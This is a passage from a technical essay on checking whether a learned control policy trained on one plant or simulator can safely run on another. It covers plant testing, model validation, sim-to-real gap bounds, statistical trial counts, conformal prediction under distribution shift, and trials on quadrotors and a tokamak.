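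The second deethanizer test is the better pattern for a plant that will receive a learned policy. The existing controller keeps the plant stable while the engineers change its set-point. The learned policy should not control the plant during this test, because nobody yet knows whether it is stable there.

Darby and colleagues estimate that testing and modelling often take more than half the time of an MPC project. An owner who copies a policy from another plant avoids training but still has to do most of this work. Few practitioners would advise skipping it. In *Detection of Significant Model-Plant Mismatch from Routine Operation Data*, Kano, Shigi and colleagues report a Japanese survey covering 305 MPC applications, in which careful modelling was the most frequently named key to success, with 37 per cent of the answers.

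### From a step response to three numbers

The simplest useful model, which engineers call first order plus dead time, has only a gain, a time constant and a dead time. An engineer can read all three from one clean step response. Suppose that opening plant B's valve by 5 points eventually raises the reading by 8 points. The gain is 8/5 = 1.6. In this model, the reading covers 28.3 per cent of its final change a third of a time constant after the dead time ends, and 63.2 per cent after one full time constant. On plant B, the reading has risen 2.3 points 7.3 minutes after the step and 5.1 points after 14 minutes. The 6.7 minutes between them are two thirds of the time constant, so the time constant is 10 minutes. Subtracting 10 from 14 leaves a dead time of 4 minutes.

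Real readings are noisy, so a second test would give slightly different numbers, and a confidence interval expresses that scatter. Take a third vessel of the same design, whose reading rises by 6 points after a 5-point step. Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the engineer averages eight readings from before the step and eight from after the plant has settled. The standard error of the difference is

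0.5 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.25 points

Dividing by the 5-point step gives a standard error of 0.05 for the gain. About 95 per cent of such estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value, so the engineer reports a gain of 1.2 ± 0.1.

Software fits the dead time and the time constant to the whole curve by choosing the values that minimise the sum of squared errors. If a dead time half a minute longer fits nearly as well, the interval is wide. Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković give the general result in *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems*: with enough data, the errors in the fitted parameters follow a bell curve whose width depends on how strongly each parameter affects the model's predictions. The result assumes that the true plant is one the model can represent. For example, the fit for the third vessel might give a dead time of 3 ± 0.5 minutes.

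Zhu's rule for narrowing such intervals is that doubling the size of the test signal or quadrupling the length of the test halves the error. The calculation above is consistent with this, since either a 10-point step or 32 readings on each side of a 5-point step would give ± 0.05. Larger steps therefore save a lot of time, up to the size at which the plant stops responding in proportion, as the deethanizer did. The calculation also assumes that the errors in neighbouring readings are independent. If the feed slowly warms during the test, the eight later readings will all be too high, and the true uncertainty will be larger than ± 0.1.

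### Why recordings of normal operation may not be enough

A plant that already runs has months of recordings, and using them would cost nothing. Unfortunately they come from a closed loop, in which the controller chose every valve movement in response to the temperature. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, shows the difficulty in a few lines. Let y be the temperature's deviation from the set-point, u the valve's deviation from its usual position and e a random disturbance. The plant and a simple proportional controller are

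y(t) + a y(t−1) = b u(t−1) + e(t)

u(t) = −f y(t)

Substituting the controller into the plant gives

y(t) = −(a + bf) y(t−1) + e(t)

The recordings therefore depend on a and b only through the sum a + bf. Adding fγ to a and subtracting γ from b leaves this sum unchanged for any γ. Suppose f = 2. A plant with a = −0.9 and b = 0.1 has a gain b/(1 + a) of 1, while one with a = −0.96 and b = 0.13 has a gain of 3.25. Both have a + bf = −0.7, so they produce the same kind of recording, and you could not tell them apart even with years of data. Worse, the valve is always most open when the vessel is coldest, so someone who plotted temperature against valve position might conclude that steam cools the vessel.

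A policy with frozen weights is also a fixed function of its inputs, so recordings made while it runs can have the same defect. Controlling the plant well does not prevent this. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) gives a case in which running a nearly optimal fixed policy loses information about the parameters that matter for control.

Routine data are sometimes enough to identify a plant. Bazanella and colleagues prove that disturbances alone suffice if the controller is complex enough relative to the model. Dead time also helps, because it separates a valve movement from its effect. Shardt and Huang, in *Minimal Required Excitation for Closed-Loop Identification*, derive a formula for how much the set-point has to move. For PI control of a first-order plant with a first-order disturbance, it doesn't have to move at all if the dead time is at least three sampling intervals.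 With one reading a minute, plant B meets this condition. Plant A doesn't, but a single set-point step would be enough.

Being able to identify a plant in theory does not guarantee a useful estimate. Shardt and Huang simulated a heated tank with a time constant of 200 seconds, running 100 simulations at each sampling rate. With one set-point step, the estimates of the time constant had a standard deviation of about 5.5 seconds. Without the step, the standard deviation was 90 seconds, even after they discarded about 20 estimates above 400 seconds.

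Engineers can break the fixed link between output and input by moving the set-point, as they did on the deethanizer, or by switching the controller between two gains. Two gains f₁ and f₂ give two different sums, a + bf₁ and a + bf₂, from which engineers can solve for a and b.

The fitting method also needs care, because feedback makes the valve's position depend on earlier disturbances. In *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems, Lecture 10*, Enqvist fits a model to 10,000 samples from a loop with a moving set-point. The model has the right form for the plant, but its estimate of the plant is wrong because it treats the disturbance too simply. A model that also describes the disturbance properly estimates the plant correctly. Newer methods that use neural networks as plant models still need excitation. For example, the set-up in *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems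 with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) adds an external signal to the controller's output.

### Checking the fitted model

Engineers compare the model's predictions with recordings they did not use to fit it. The difference between a measured output and its prediction is called a residual. If the model describes both the plant and the disturbances correctly, one-step-ahead residuals are white noise, meaning that earlier residuals do not help predict later ones. For N readings, about 95 per cent of the correlations between residuals at different times should then lie within ±1.96/√N, which is about ±0.1 for 400 readings. If many fall outside that band, the model describes the plant or the disturbances incorrectly.

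For someone moving a policy, correlation between the residuals and earlier valve movements is more informative than whiteness. Kano and colleagues write the residual as the plant-model mismatch applied to the input, plus the disturbance. If the model's gain is 1.2 and the plant's is 1.6, a quarter of the effect of every valve movement remains in the residual. If the residuals are not white but are uncorrelated with the input, the fault is probably in the disturbance model, which does not affect stability. This inference is safest when the test signal is independent of the disturbances, because feedback can also create correlations.

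A long recording can make a trivial mismatch statistically significant. *Model-plant mismatch detection and model update* (Olivier and Craig, 2012) used 99 per cent confidence limits on a simulated ore mill but recommended a fixed threshold for industrial use, such as a correlation of 0.4. Missing a serious mismatch is more dangerous here than flagging a trivial one. If the valve hardly moved during the recording, even a large error in the model's gain leaves almost nothing in the residuals, so a bad model passes the test.

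Zhu doubts that a good overall fit means much when several inputs move at once, because it can conceal one poorly modelled response. His software calculates an error bound for each response and compares it with the response at the frequencies important for control. It then grades the model from A to D, and engineers normally use only models graded A or B. For the third vessel and the example policy, the important frequency is 0.25k = 0.3 radians per minute, or a period of about 21 minutes. A test using only hour-long steps would measure the final gain well but the response at this frequency rather poorly.

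### Rejecting a model and its error bound

These checks treat anything the model doesn't explain as noise. Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, object that a linear model whose only uncertainty is added noise can't account for an unexpected loss of stability. Noise doesn't make a stable linear loop unstable, but an error in the plant model can. They therefore add bounds on the noise and the plant error to the model, and test whether some combination within those bounds could have produced the recording exactly. If none could, the engineer has to reject the model or its bounds.

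If some combination fits, the model has passed one experiment and may fail the next. In their words, "it is never possible to validate a model, only to invalidate it". Suppose an engineer believes that a plant's gain is between 1.1 and 1.3 and that a measured change is wrong by at most 0.5 points. After a 5-point step, the measured change should be between 5 and 7 points. Plant B would give at least 7.5, so the engineer would reject the bounds. A plant with a gain of 1.4 might well give 6.8, which is within the expected range, so the engineer would keep them. A 12-point step would reveal the error, because the bounds allow at most 16.1 points and this plant would give at least 16.3.

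Set-membership methods use the same reasoning to find the bounds in the first place. They assume a hard limit on the noise and keep every parameter value that could have produced the data. With a limit of 0.5 points, a change of 6 points after a 5-point step leaves gains from 1.1 to 1.3. A repeat that gives 6.3 points leaves gains from 1.16 to 1.36, so only those from 1.16 to 1.3 fit both results. A third result of 7.2 points would require a gain of at least 1.34, so no gain would fit all three. *Probabilistic and Set-based Model Invalidation and Estimation using LMIs* (2013) calls this kind of result an invalidity certificate. It proves that some assumption is false, but the engineer must still find out whether the plant changed, the noise limit was too low or the model has the wrong form.

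The result depends heavily on the assumed limit, and the data do not supply a safe one. Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan (2025), in *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification*, calculate both the smallest uncertainty that could explain the data and the largest that the data allow. They prove that more data can raise the smallest value but never lower it. In the example, a noise limit of 0.15 points is enough to explain the first two steps, but the third raises it to 0.6. An engineer who stopped after two steps and adopted 0.15 would have set the limit at a quarter of the value needed to explain all three.

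### From the test to the stability limit

The third vessel has a gain of 1.2 ± 0.1 and a dead time of 3 ± 0.5 minutes. The worst combination is the largest gain with the longest dead time:

kθ = 1.3 × 3.5 = 4.55

This is below 6.28, so the example policy should be stable there. A test a quarter as long would roughly double the width of both intervals, but the worst product would be 1.4 × 4 = 5.6, still below the limit. The precision a test needs therefore depends on how close the plant is to the limit. With the original precision, plant B's product could be from 1.5 × 3.5 = 5.25 to 1.7 × 4.5 = 7.65. That range includes 6.28, so the engineer couldn't tell whether the policy would be stable on plant B, which is reason enough not to connect it.

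The calculation for the third vessel relies on several assumptions. If each interval holds with 95 per cent confidence, both hold together with at least 90 per cent confidence. Raising the joint confidence to 95 per cent requires intervals about 14 per cent wider, which makes the worst product 4.69.

The limit of 6.28 is also based on a time constant of 10 minutes, equal to the policy's integral time. A shorter time constant makes the plant respond faster and the loop less stable. At the worst gain and dead time, the loop becomes unstable if the time constant falls below about 6.6 minutes, so the engineer needs an interval for the time constant as well.

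The plant must also have the assumed form, with one valve, one reading and a first-order response. Darby and colleagues say that plants with recycled streams, heat exchange between units or embedded PID loops usually need more complicated models. Even the pilot-scale distillation column that Kano and colleagues use as a test case has four interacting responses, which link its reflux and steam flows to its two product compositions and have dead times from 1 to 7 minutes. Engineers can analyse such a column, but they need a method other than multiplying one gain by one dead time.

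Finally, the policy must behave like the PI controller. A piece that reacts twice as strongly has a limit of 3.14, so even the central estimate of 1.2 × 3 = 3.6 would be too high. A stable loop can also control the temperature poorly. In the worst case of 4.55, the temperature would still swing after a disturbance, and each sixteen-minute cycle would be more than a third as large as the one before.

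### Using the test for a learned policy

The engineers cannot insert the fitted model into a learned policy, but they can feed the recorded valve movements into the simulator that trained the policy and compare its output with the plant's. A simulator of plant A, with a gain of 1 and a dead time of 2 minutes, would fail this comparison on the third vessel, so good results in that simulator would be weak evidence about this plant. The engineers can also use the intervals in a margin calculation like the one above. The ν-gap estimate of Guerrero and colleagues is an alternative to fitting a model, although their analysis assumes noise-free recordings.

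A short test covers only a small part of the conditions the policy will face. Engineers keep their test moves small enough for a linear model to fit, so they learn little about how the plant behaves after a large upset, when a network is also hardest to predict. In an interview with McMillan and Weiner (2013), in *Model Predictive Control*, Mark Darby advises testing near the expected limits as well as at the normal operating point. This helps, but engineers won't cut off a plant's steam supply for a test. Darby and colleagues also point out that certain operating conditions and limits occur only at particular times of year, so testing them has to wait until then.

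The plant also changes after the test. In the ore mill that Olivier and Craig simulated, the hardness of the incoming ore varies in normal operation, and the mill's gains were uncertain by 11 to 65 per cent, according to industrial experiments. If the third vessel's gain rose by 65 per cent, to 1.98, the worst product would be 6.93 and the policy could become unstable, even if the original test was correct. Darby and colleagues advise engineers to test again when control gets worse after a change to the process. Engineers using MPC can then update the model inside the controller, but if a frozen policy no longer suits the plant, they can only retrain it or take it out of service.

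## Bounding the gap between the training simulator and the plant

A plant test can show that a simulator is wrong, but not how much the error matters. The error matters a great deal for most learned controllers because they were trained entirely in simulation. A policy's simulated results are evidence about a real plant only to the extent that someone can bound the difference between the simulator and the plant.

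### Training on many plants at once

Engineers often use domain randomisation to guard against errors in the simulator. Before each training run, the software draws the simulator's parameters at random from chosen ranges, for example a gain between 0.8 and 1.4 and a dead time between 1 and 4 minutes. Training optimises one set of weights for reward across all of these simulated plants, so it favours actions that work on most of them. This usually reduces performance somewhat, because a policy that suits many plants tends to be more cautious than one tuned for a single plant.

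If the time constant stays at 10 minutes, the example policy is stable on every plant in these ranges, because the largest product kθ is 1.4 × 4 = 5.6, below the limit of 6.28. Plant B's gain is just outside the range, and a thousand successes inside the range would not show that the policy fails on Plant B.

Widening the ranges to include plant B is not enough either. With gains from 0.5 to 2 and dead times from 1 to 5 minutes, all equally likely, the example policy is unstable on 13 per cent of the plants, including B. Training normally maximises the average reward, which can still be good if the policy does well on the other 87 per cent. Short training runs make the problem even harder to see, since the swings on plant B take hours to double. An engineer who wants evidence about B should therefore look at the results for simulated plants close to B rather than the average.

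Randomisation also varies only what somebody thought to vary. If the simulator has no valve stiction, none of its random plants has any.

### When a simulated improvement is real

An owner usually wants to know whether the policy will beat the existing controller. Let J be a controller's running cost, such as the steam it uses plus a penalty for temperature errors. Huh (2026), in *Amortized Feedback Planning*, gives a simple condition. If the simulated and real costs differ by at most e₁ for the new policy and at most e₀ for the old controller, then

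J_plant(new) − J_plant(old) ≤ J_sim(new) − J_sim(old) + e₁ + e₀

If the new policy's cost in the simulator is lower than the old controller's by more than e₁ + e₀, it is also lower on the plant. This sum covers the worst case, in which the simulator underestimates the new policy's cost by e₁ and overestimates the old controller's by e₀.

Suppose the old controller costs 100 a day in the simulator and the policy costs 88. If e₁ and e₀ are both 5, the policy saves at least 2 a day on the plant. If e₁ is 9 instead, a saving is no longer guaranteed, although the policy may still be cheaper.

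The bounds are useful only if they are tight. In one of Huh's simulated tasks, thrust control, a refinement lowered a policy's cost from 1.698 to 1.656, about 2.5 per cent. To guarantee an improvement of that size in advance, a model would have to predict each policy's cost to within about 1.2 per cent. Huh warns that both bounds need separate evidence. The covariance of a fitted model's predictions is not enough, because it omits errors in the model's parameters.

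Evidence for e₀ is easy to get because the old controller already runs on the plant. The owner can even do without e₀ by comparing the policy's worst-case cost, 88 + e₁, with the old controller's measured cost. Measuring e₁ directly, however, would mean running the policy on the new plant, which is the step the evidence is supposed to justify. If the simulator describes plant A and the new plant is B, e₁ cannot be modest, because the swings and their cost keep growing until the valve reaches its stops.

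### Measuring the gap one step at a time

The simulator's error is easier to bound over a single time step than over a whole run. For example, suppose a simulator of plant A is used to predict the gain-only plant, which has B's gain and A's dead time. Over one minute, the difference in gain makes the simulated temperature wrong by 0.057 points for every point the valve is from its usual position. The error is about 0.3 points when the valve is 5 points away and 1.1 when it is 20 points away. A single bound large enough for the second case would be far too loose for the first.

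In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) compare a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator that includes random noise. Their simulation-gap function γ(x, u) bounds the difference between the model's next state and the simulator's average next state, and the bound depends on the current state x and input u.

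To find it, they choose sample states so densely that every possible state is within a distance r of one of them. At each sample, and for each permitted input, they run the model once and the simulator many times for a single time step, then average the simulator's results. An optimiser fits a formula g(x, u), such as a polynomial, that exceeds every measured difference by at least a margin δ₁ and has the lowest possible maximum. So far this covers only the sampled states. For the states in between, they estimate a Lipschitz bound c on how fast the difference and the formula can change, and add c times r. The result is

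γ(x, u) = g(x, u) + c r + δ₂

The margins δ₁ and δ₂ are there because an average of n noisy runs is not the exact average. If the variance of the simulator's output is at most V, the probabilities that the two margins are too small are at most

β₁ = V / (δ₁² n) and β₂ = 2V / (δ₂² n)

so γ holds with probability at least 1 − β₁ − β₂. For a system with several state variables, one subtracts the β values of all of them. Denser samples reduce r and more repeats allow smaller margins, so the bound gets tighter as the computing bill grows.

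In the main experiment, a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The researchers' earlier method treated the simulator as deterministic, and a controller that relied on its gap collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from the same starting point. A controller designed with the new gap had no collisions in 1,000 runs, and the theorem gave it a guarantee of 95.95 per cent. In a second experiment, with a pendulum, the guarantee was 93.8 per cent.

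These guarantees cover only the average trajectory. A vessel that runs 10 points too hot half the time and 10 points too cold the other half is on its set-point on average. The 1,000 runs without a collision are arguably better evidence than the theorem, because they concern individual runs. By the sampling rule explained below, they support a collision probability under 0.3 per cent from that starting point.

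The published percentages should also be read with care. For the robot's position, the paper's variance bound of 0.007, margins of 0.01 and 1,000 repeats give a β₁ of 0.07, but the published value is 0.0028. Covering the robot's positions and headings at the stated spacing would also take over two million sample states, each with 441 inputs and 1,000 repeats. That is more than a trillion short runs, which can hardly have fitted into the reported 8.7 hours of data collection, and a similar number would be impossible on a steam-heated vessel.

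More importantly for redeployment, the "real" system in both experiments is itself a simulator, Gazebo for the robot and PyBullet for the pendulum. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that these simulators are close to reality and leave measurements on real equipment to future work. They also design each controller to account for the gap. The owner of a finished policy can't do that, and would have to check whether the policy tolerates a disturbance as large as γ at every step.

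### The gap on real robots

An earlier, simpler version of the idea did use hardware. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) compared a basic vehicle model with the small wheeled robots in Georgia Tech's Robotarium laboratory and with a four-legged walking robot. They sent a robot to a random position, gave it a random command, and recorded how far its next position and heading were from the model's prediction. They took the largest difference in N such samples as the gap.

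The sampling bound says how far to trust that number. With confidence

1 − (1 − ε)^N

a new sample will exceed the gap with a probability of at most ε. The reasoning is short. If some kind of outcome has a probability of more than ε, the chance that N independent samples all miss it is less than (1 − ε)^N. This is the rule that Renganathan applied to randomly drawn plants, solved for the confidence instead of the number of samples.

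On the Robotarium, 600 samples gave a gap of 0.198, which new samples should exceed at most 0.5 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence. The full set of 2,400 samples the researchers had collected was consistent with this bound. For the walking robot they had only 100 samples, enough to bound the rate at which new samples exceed the gap at 3 per cent.

They then added random disturbances to the model, up to the size of the gap, and revised their controllers until simulated trials supported a success rate of at least 99 per cent. Without retuning, the controllers succeeded in all 40 runs on the Robotarium and all 10 on the walking robot. This is encouraging and, unlike the TurtleBot result, involves real motors and floors. Taken alone, though, 40 runs without a failure support only the claim that the failure probability is below 7.2 per cent, and 10 such runs support only a bound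 of 26 per cent.

The simulated success rate does not guarantee the same rate on the hardware, because the bound on the gap applies to one step at a time. If a simulated test lasts 200 steps and each step independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of exceeding the bound, the chance that at least one step does so is 63 per cent. The simulated disturbances also change at random from step to step, whereas a wrong gain pushes the temperature in the same direction for as long as the valve stays on one side of its usual position. A controller can tolerate the random disturbances much more easily.

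The gap also depends on where the machine operates. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, scored how well a walking robot held its commanded speed, with scores below zero counting as failures. With the same robot and simulator, the gap in the score was 0.105 in the laboratory and 0.127 on a ramp of about four degrees. The worst simulated score was 0.014. Subtracting the laboratory gap gives −0.091, so a failure was possible, and the worst laboratory run did fail, scoring −0.045. The researchers suspect that the battery was running down. Plant B differs from plant A in more than the slope of the floor, so a gap measured on A is a poor substitute for one measured on B.

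### What 299 clean trials support

The sampling bound works just as well for whole trials that either pass or fail. Suppose an engineer runs a policy through 299 random trials without a failure. The confidence that its failure probability is below 1 per cent is

1 − 0.99^299 = 0.9505

or just over 95 per cent, and 298 trials would fall just short. Showing that the probability is below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 clean trials.

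*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) extends the calculation to trials with some failures. After k failures in N trials, the probability of a safe run follows a beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. With no failures, this gives the same 299 trials. If one trial fails, the engineer needs 473 in total to make the same claim.

The confidence applies to a policy chosen before the trials begin. Akella and colleagues tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot before they found one that passed. If ten policies each fail slightly more than 1 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of them completes 299 trials without a failure is about 40 per cent. Testing the policy that passed on fresh trials corrects for this selection, and Akella and colleagues checked their final controllers on 20,000 simulated scenarios.

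The trials must also be independent draws from the conditions in which the policy will be used, which is harder to achieve, even for a single plant. If all 299 disturbances come from one week in July, they share the same feed and weather, so the engineer can learn little from them about January.

Suppose the trials take place on plant A and the claim concerns plant B. A trial is a failure if the temperature is still swinging a day after a small disturbance. On plant A, every disturbance dies out, so the policy passes all 299 trials and the engineer can correctly claim a failure probability below 1 per cent. On plant B, the swings grow after every disturbance, so the failure probability is 100 per cent. The formula has no term for the plant, and more trials on plant A would not change the result on plant B.

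As with Renganathan's sampling test, trials without failures on simulated plants support a claim only about the range that the software draws from. Simulated trials are still worth running because they take little effort and can expose a bad policy quickly. On the wider range that includes plant B, the example policy would probably fail within the first ten or twenty trials.

### Conformal prediction when the plant changes

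Conformal prediction puts an error band around a simulator's predictions. An engineer takes 99 recorded runs, finds the largest prediction error in each, and sorts the 99 values from smallest to largest. There is at least a 95 per cent probability that the largest error in a new run will be no larger than the 95th value. This holds for any simulator, however crude, and any distribution of errors, provided the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, which means its error is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking. If the recorded runs come from plant A and plant B tends to produce larger errors, a run on B doesn't meet this condition.

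Researchers who estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation from photographs have to calibrate on synthetic images, because they have no reliable labels for pictures taken in orbit. In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026), calibration on 1,000 synthetic images gave roughly the intended coverage on other synthetic images. On one set of real images, the prediction regions for one version of the network contained the true orientation only 9 to 13 per cent of the time. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) points out that this failure is hard to notice because the regions keep a plausible size and shape. Similarly, a temperature band calibrated on plant A would look just as plausible on plant B, even if it rarely contained the true temperature there.

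A guarantee can still hold in weaker form after a small shift in distribution. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves this for an optimisation problem, using the total variation distance ρ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The guaranteed probability falls by at most ρ, so a 95 per cent guarantee is still at least 92 per cent if ρ is 0.03. The probability that the temperature has settled after a day is 1 on plant A and 0 on plant B, so ρ is 1 and the bound leaves no guarantee.

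Robust versions of conformal prediction widen the band in advance to allow for a shift up to an assumed size. Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, used one in a motion planner and reported safe behaviour under several kinds of shift, though only in a simulator. The method can handle only a limited amount of shift. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) explains that the assumed shift restricts which failure probabilities and numbers of recordings are possible.

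*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) targeted 90 per cent coverage in its case studies, so its method could only allow for a shift of less than 0.1. The real shift was much larger, and even the shift in data supposedly from the original conditions exceeded this limit. Coverage missed the target in nearly all cases.

Another approach gives more weight to the recordings that most resemble the new conditions. This requires the ratio of each recording's probability under the new conditions to its probability under the old ones, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) calls the difficulty of finding such quantities a main obstacle to using these methods in practice. An engineer needs data from plant B to choose either the weights or the size of the shift. With enough of those data, the engineer could calibrate on B and skip the correction.

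### Models that predict a range of behaviour

Conformance testing measures how far apart the behaviour of two systems can be when they receive the same inputs. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) uses the probability distribution of that distance. Suppose the simulated temperature always stays at least 3 degrees below its limit, and the plant's temperature stays within 2 degrees of the simulated one in 95 per cent of runs. The plant then stays at least 1 degree below the limit in at least 95 per cent of runs. The distance has to be measured with the policy in control, or on inputs like those it would produce. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) presents a related method for estimating how a simulator's error varies across scenarios, which can show a few very bad cases even when the average error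 is low.

A model can also predict a range of behaviour. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, explain which properties carry over from such a model to the plant. If the model's range at each moment contains every temperature the plant could have at that moment, which they call reachset conformance, a proof that the model never exceeds a limit also holds for the plant. A rule such as "whenever the temperature leaves its band, it returns within ten minutes" links different moments of the same run, so carrying over a proof of it requires a stricter property called trace conformance, which means that the model can reproduce the plant's whole runs.

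Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, built reachset-conformant models of a car brake on a test bench. They started with an ordinary model, added uncertain terms to it, and had an optimiser find the smallest uncertainty that still enclosed every recorded run. If p is the number of uncertainty sizes to fit and n the number of recorded tests, the expected probability that the model encloses a new run is at least

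1 − p / (n + 1)

One model with six sizes enclosed six tests run under dry, wet and corroded conditions, as well as both tests that the researchers had held back. However, the formula guarantees only a 14 per cent chance that the model will enclose a new test, and raising that to 95 per cent would take 119 tests. The researchers say that a useful guarantee needs many more tests, with more varied inputs. All of their tests used the same brake disc, pad and commanded pressure.

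They then doubled a gain in the brake's pressure controller, a change similar to the move from plant A to plant B. The pressure now rose faster, and for part of the time between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds it was outside the range that the old model predicted. After they refitted the uncertainty with one new test, the predicted range contained the whole run. Lützow and colleagues state that no statistical guarantee exists after such a change until enough new measurements are available. Until then, engineers can use their judgement to widen the range and check whether it still stays within the limits. That would be a sensible first check for a policy moving to plant B, but its reliability depends on the engineers' judgement.

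Their main theorem could reduce new testing. If the models of the parts are each reachset-conformant, the combined model is too, including when the parts form a feedback loop. An engineer could therefore model the valve and the vessel separately and, if plant B differed from plant A only in its valve, test only the new valve. However, the statistical guarantee also requires the steam flows that the new valve sends to the vessel to be exchangeable with those in the vessel's old tests. A larger valve produces larger changes in steam flow, so the engineer might have to test the vessel again even though the vessel is unchanged.

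## Trials of one learned policy on several plants

The most direct evidence on whether a learned policy transfers comes from running the same policy, with fixed weights, on several machines. Such trials are easy to miscount because ten successes can also come from ten runs on one machine or from ten policies trained for ten machines, neither of which tests transfer.

### Ten quadrotors with the same weights

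The widest trial so far is *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025), which trained one neural network with 2,084 parameters to fly quadrotors and ran it on ten real ones without retraining. The lightest weighed 32 grams and the heaviest 2.4 kilograms with its payload. The ten had different motors, propellers and onboard software. One had a soft frame, although every simulated quadrotor in training was rigid.

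Before training, the researchers chose a range of plants and sampled 1,000 simulated quadrotors from it, with masses from 20 grams to 5 kilograms and thrust-to-weight ratios from 1.5 to 5. The thrust-to-weight ratio acts much like a plant's gain because it determines how strongly the quadrotor responds to its motors. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy for each quadrotor, then trained a single network to imitate all 1,000 policies.

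This network's inputs don't identify the quadrotor it is flying. It has a memory of 16 numbers, which it updates at every time step, and it can infer how the quadrotor responds from the effects of its recent commands. In simulation, a linear function of the memory explained 95 per cent of the variation in thrust-to-weight ratio. The network's response to a given error changes as the memory updates, although its weights are fixed.

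The example policy stores only the accumulated error, so it cannot detect that it is on plant B. A policy with more memory might, but it would take far longer than on a quadrotor, because the vessel has a time constant of ten minutes and a quadrotor's motors respond within about a tenth of a second. Until the policy had collected enough data, it would be controlling plant B with a poor estimate of how the plant behaves.

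All ten quadrotors flew five figure-eights in a row at each of two speeds. With 10 seconds per loop, the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the intended path was between 7 and 19 centimetres, with a mean of 11. With 5.5 seconds per loop, it was between 17 and 29 centimetres, with a mean of 20. On the faster loop, the general policy had a slightly larger error on the Crazyflie (19 centimetres) than a policy trained only for that model (17 centimetres), but it also flew the other nine quadrotors.

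The trial also had failures. Some quadrotors oscillated slowly up and down. Their velocity readings came directly from a camera system in the room, and Eschmann and colleagues suspect the readings arrived late. When they delayed the velocity signal by 10 to 30 milliseconds in simulation, the same oscillation appeared on quadrotors with different parameters. Training had varied the mass, thrust, inertia and motor lag, but not this delay. Correcting the velocity signal using the onboard accelerometer substantially reduced the oscillation without changing the policy's weights.

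The researchers also flew a simulated quadrotor with a thrust-to-weight ratio of about 12, more than twice the highest in training. The policy kept it stable but with a large error in altitude. When they limited the same machine's ratio to 5, it tracked very well. Because they had fixed the training range in advance, the first result shows how the policy performed outside that range. Researchers who choose the range after seeing the results can set it to include only the successes.

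The paper gives thrust-to-weight ratios for only four of the ten real quadrotors, and those lie between 1.75 and 3.9. It is therefore less clear how much of the range the real quadrotors covered, and the upper part may not have been tested on real hardware.

### One tokamak, many discharges

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. If the plasma is tall and narrow, any small vertical movement grows unless a controller corrects it. The plasma's current and shape vary from one run, called a discharge, to the next, so the controller acts on a somewhat different plant each time, although the vessel, coils and sensors stay the same.

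In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a simulation reconstructed from one discharge, then ran it without retuning on simulations reconstructed from four discharges, including the original. In each simulation the policy had a quarter of a second to raise the plasma by 50 millimetres, hold it there and bring it back.

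| Discharge | Settling time (ms) | Average error, late errors counting more (mm) | Largest error (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17567 (used in training) | 14 | 0.9 | 48.3 |
| 16235 | 19 | 1.0 | 36.8 |
| 16911 | 10 | 0.8 | 6.2 |
| 17287 | 15 | 0.6 | 30.8 |

The averages in the table are the paper's error scores (the integral of time multiplied by absolute error) converted to millimetres. They are so low that the large peaks must have been brief or near the start.

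An integral term added outside the network helped this policy. Without that term, the policy tracked worse than an ordinary PID controller on discharge 16235, with an average error of 4.5 millimetres against 2.1. Its settling time was still shorter, at 10 milliseconds against 77 for PID. The paper counts a controller as settled once the error has stayed within 5 millimetres for 20 milliseconds, whatever happens afterwards, so a shorter settling time does not imply better tracking.

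Integral action made an even larger difference to a conventional controller designed from a linear model, cutting its average error from 31 millimetres to 2.9. So part of the successful transfer is due to integral action, which also removes steady offset in a PI loop, and an owner might try adding it before retraining anything. The learned policy, with or without integral action, used less coil voltage than PID.

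The four plants are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because one was the training plant and Xing and colleagues had already compared the versions with and without integral action on another. They also had to multiply the simulated position reading by 2.6 to reproduce one recorded discharge and by 2.3 to reproduce another. Both factors are larger than the difference in gain between plants A and B.

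The policy then controlled the real machine in more than ten discharges and remained stable during its allotted time. In seven of them, the researchers compared 100 milliseconds of PID control with the 100 milliseconds of policy control that followed. The average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres for both, and the policy used less voltage in all seven. The lower voltage is unlikely to be luck, but PID always went first, so drift within each discharge could have contributed. All seven discharges came from the same thirty consecutive discharges, and the compared periods of policy control total 0.7 seconds.

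In one of the seven, the policy stayed in control for another 100 milliseconds after the scored period ended, while the operators reduced the plasma current. The plasma drifted from its target and its oscillations grew. Neither the weights nor the machine had changed, but the plasma now responded differently. A policy that has only run a chemical plant at steady load could deteriorate in the same way during start-ups, shutdowns and changes of load.

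### A test bench and a pendulum

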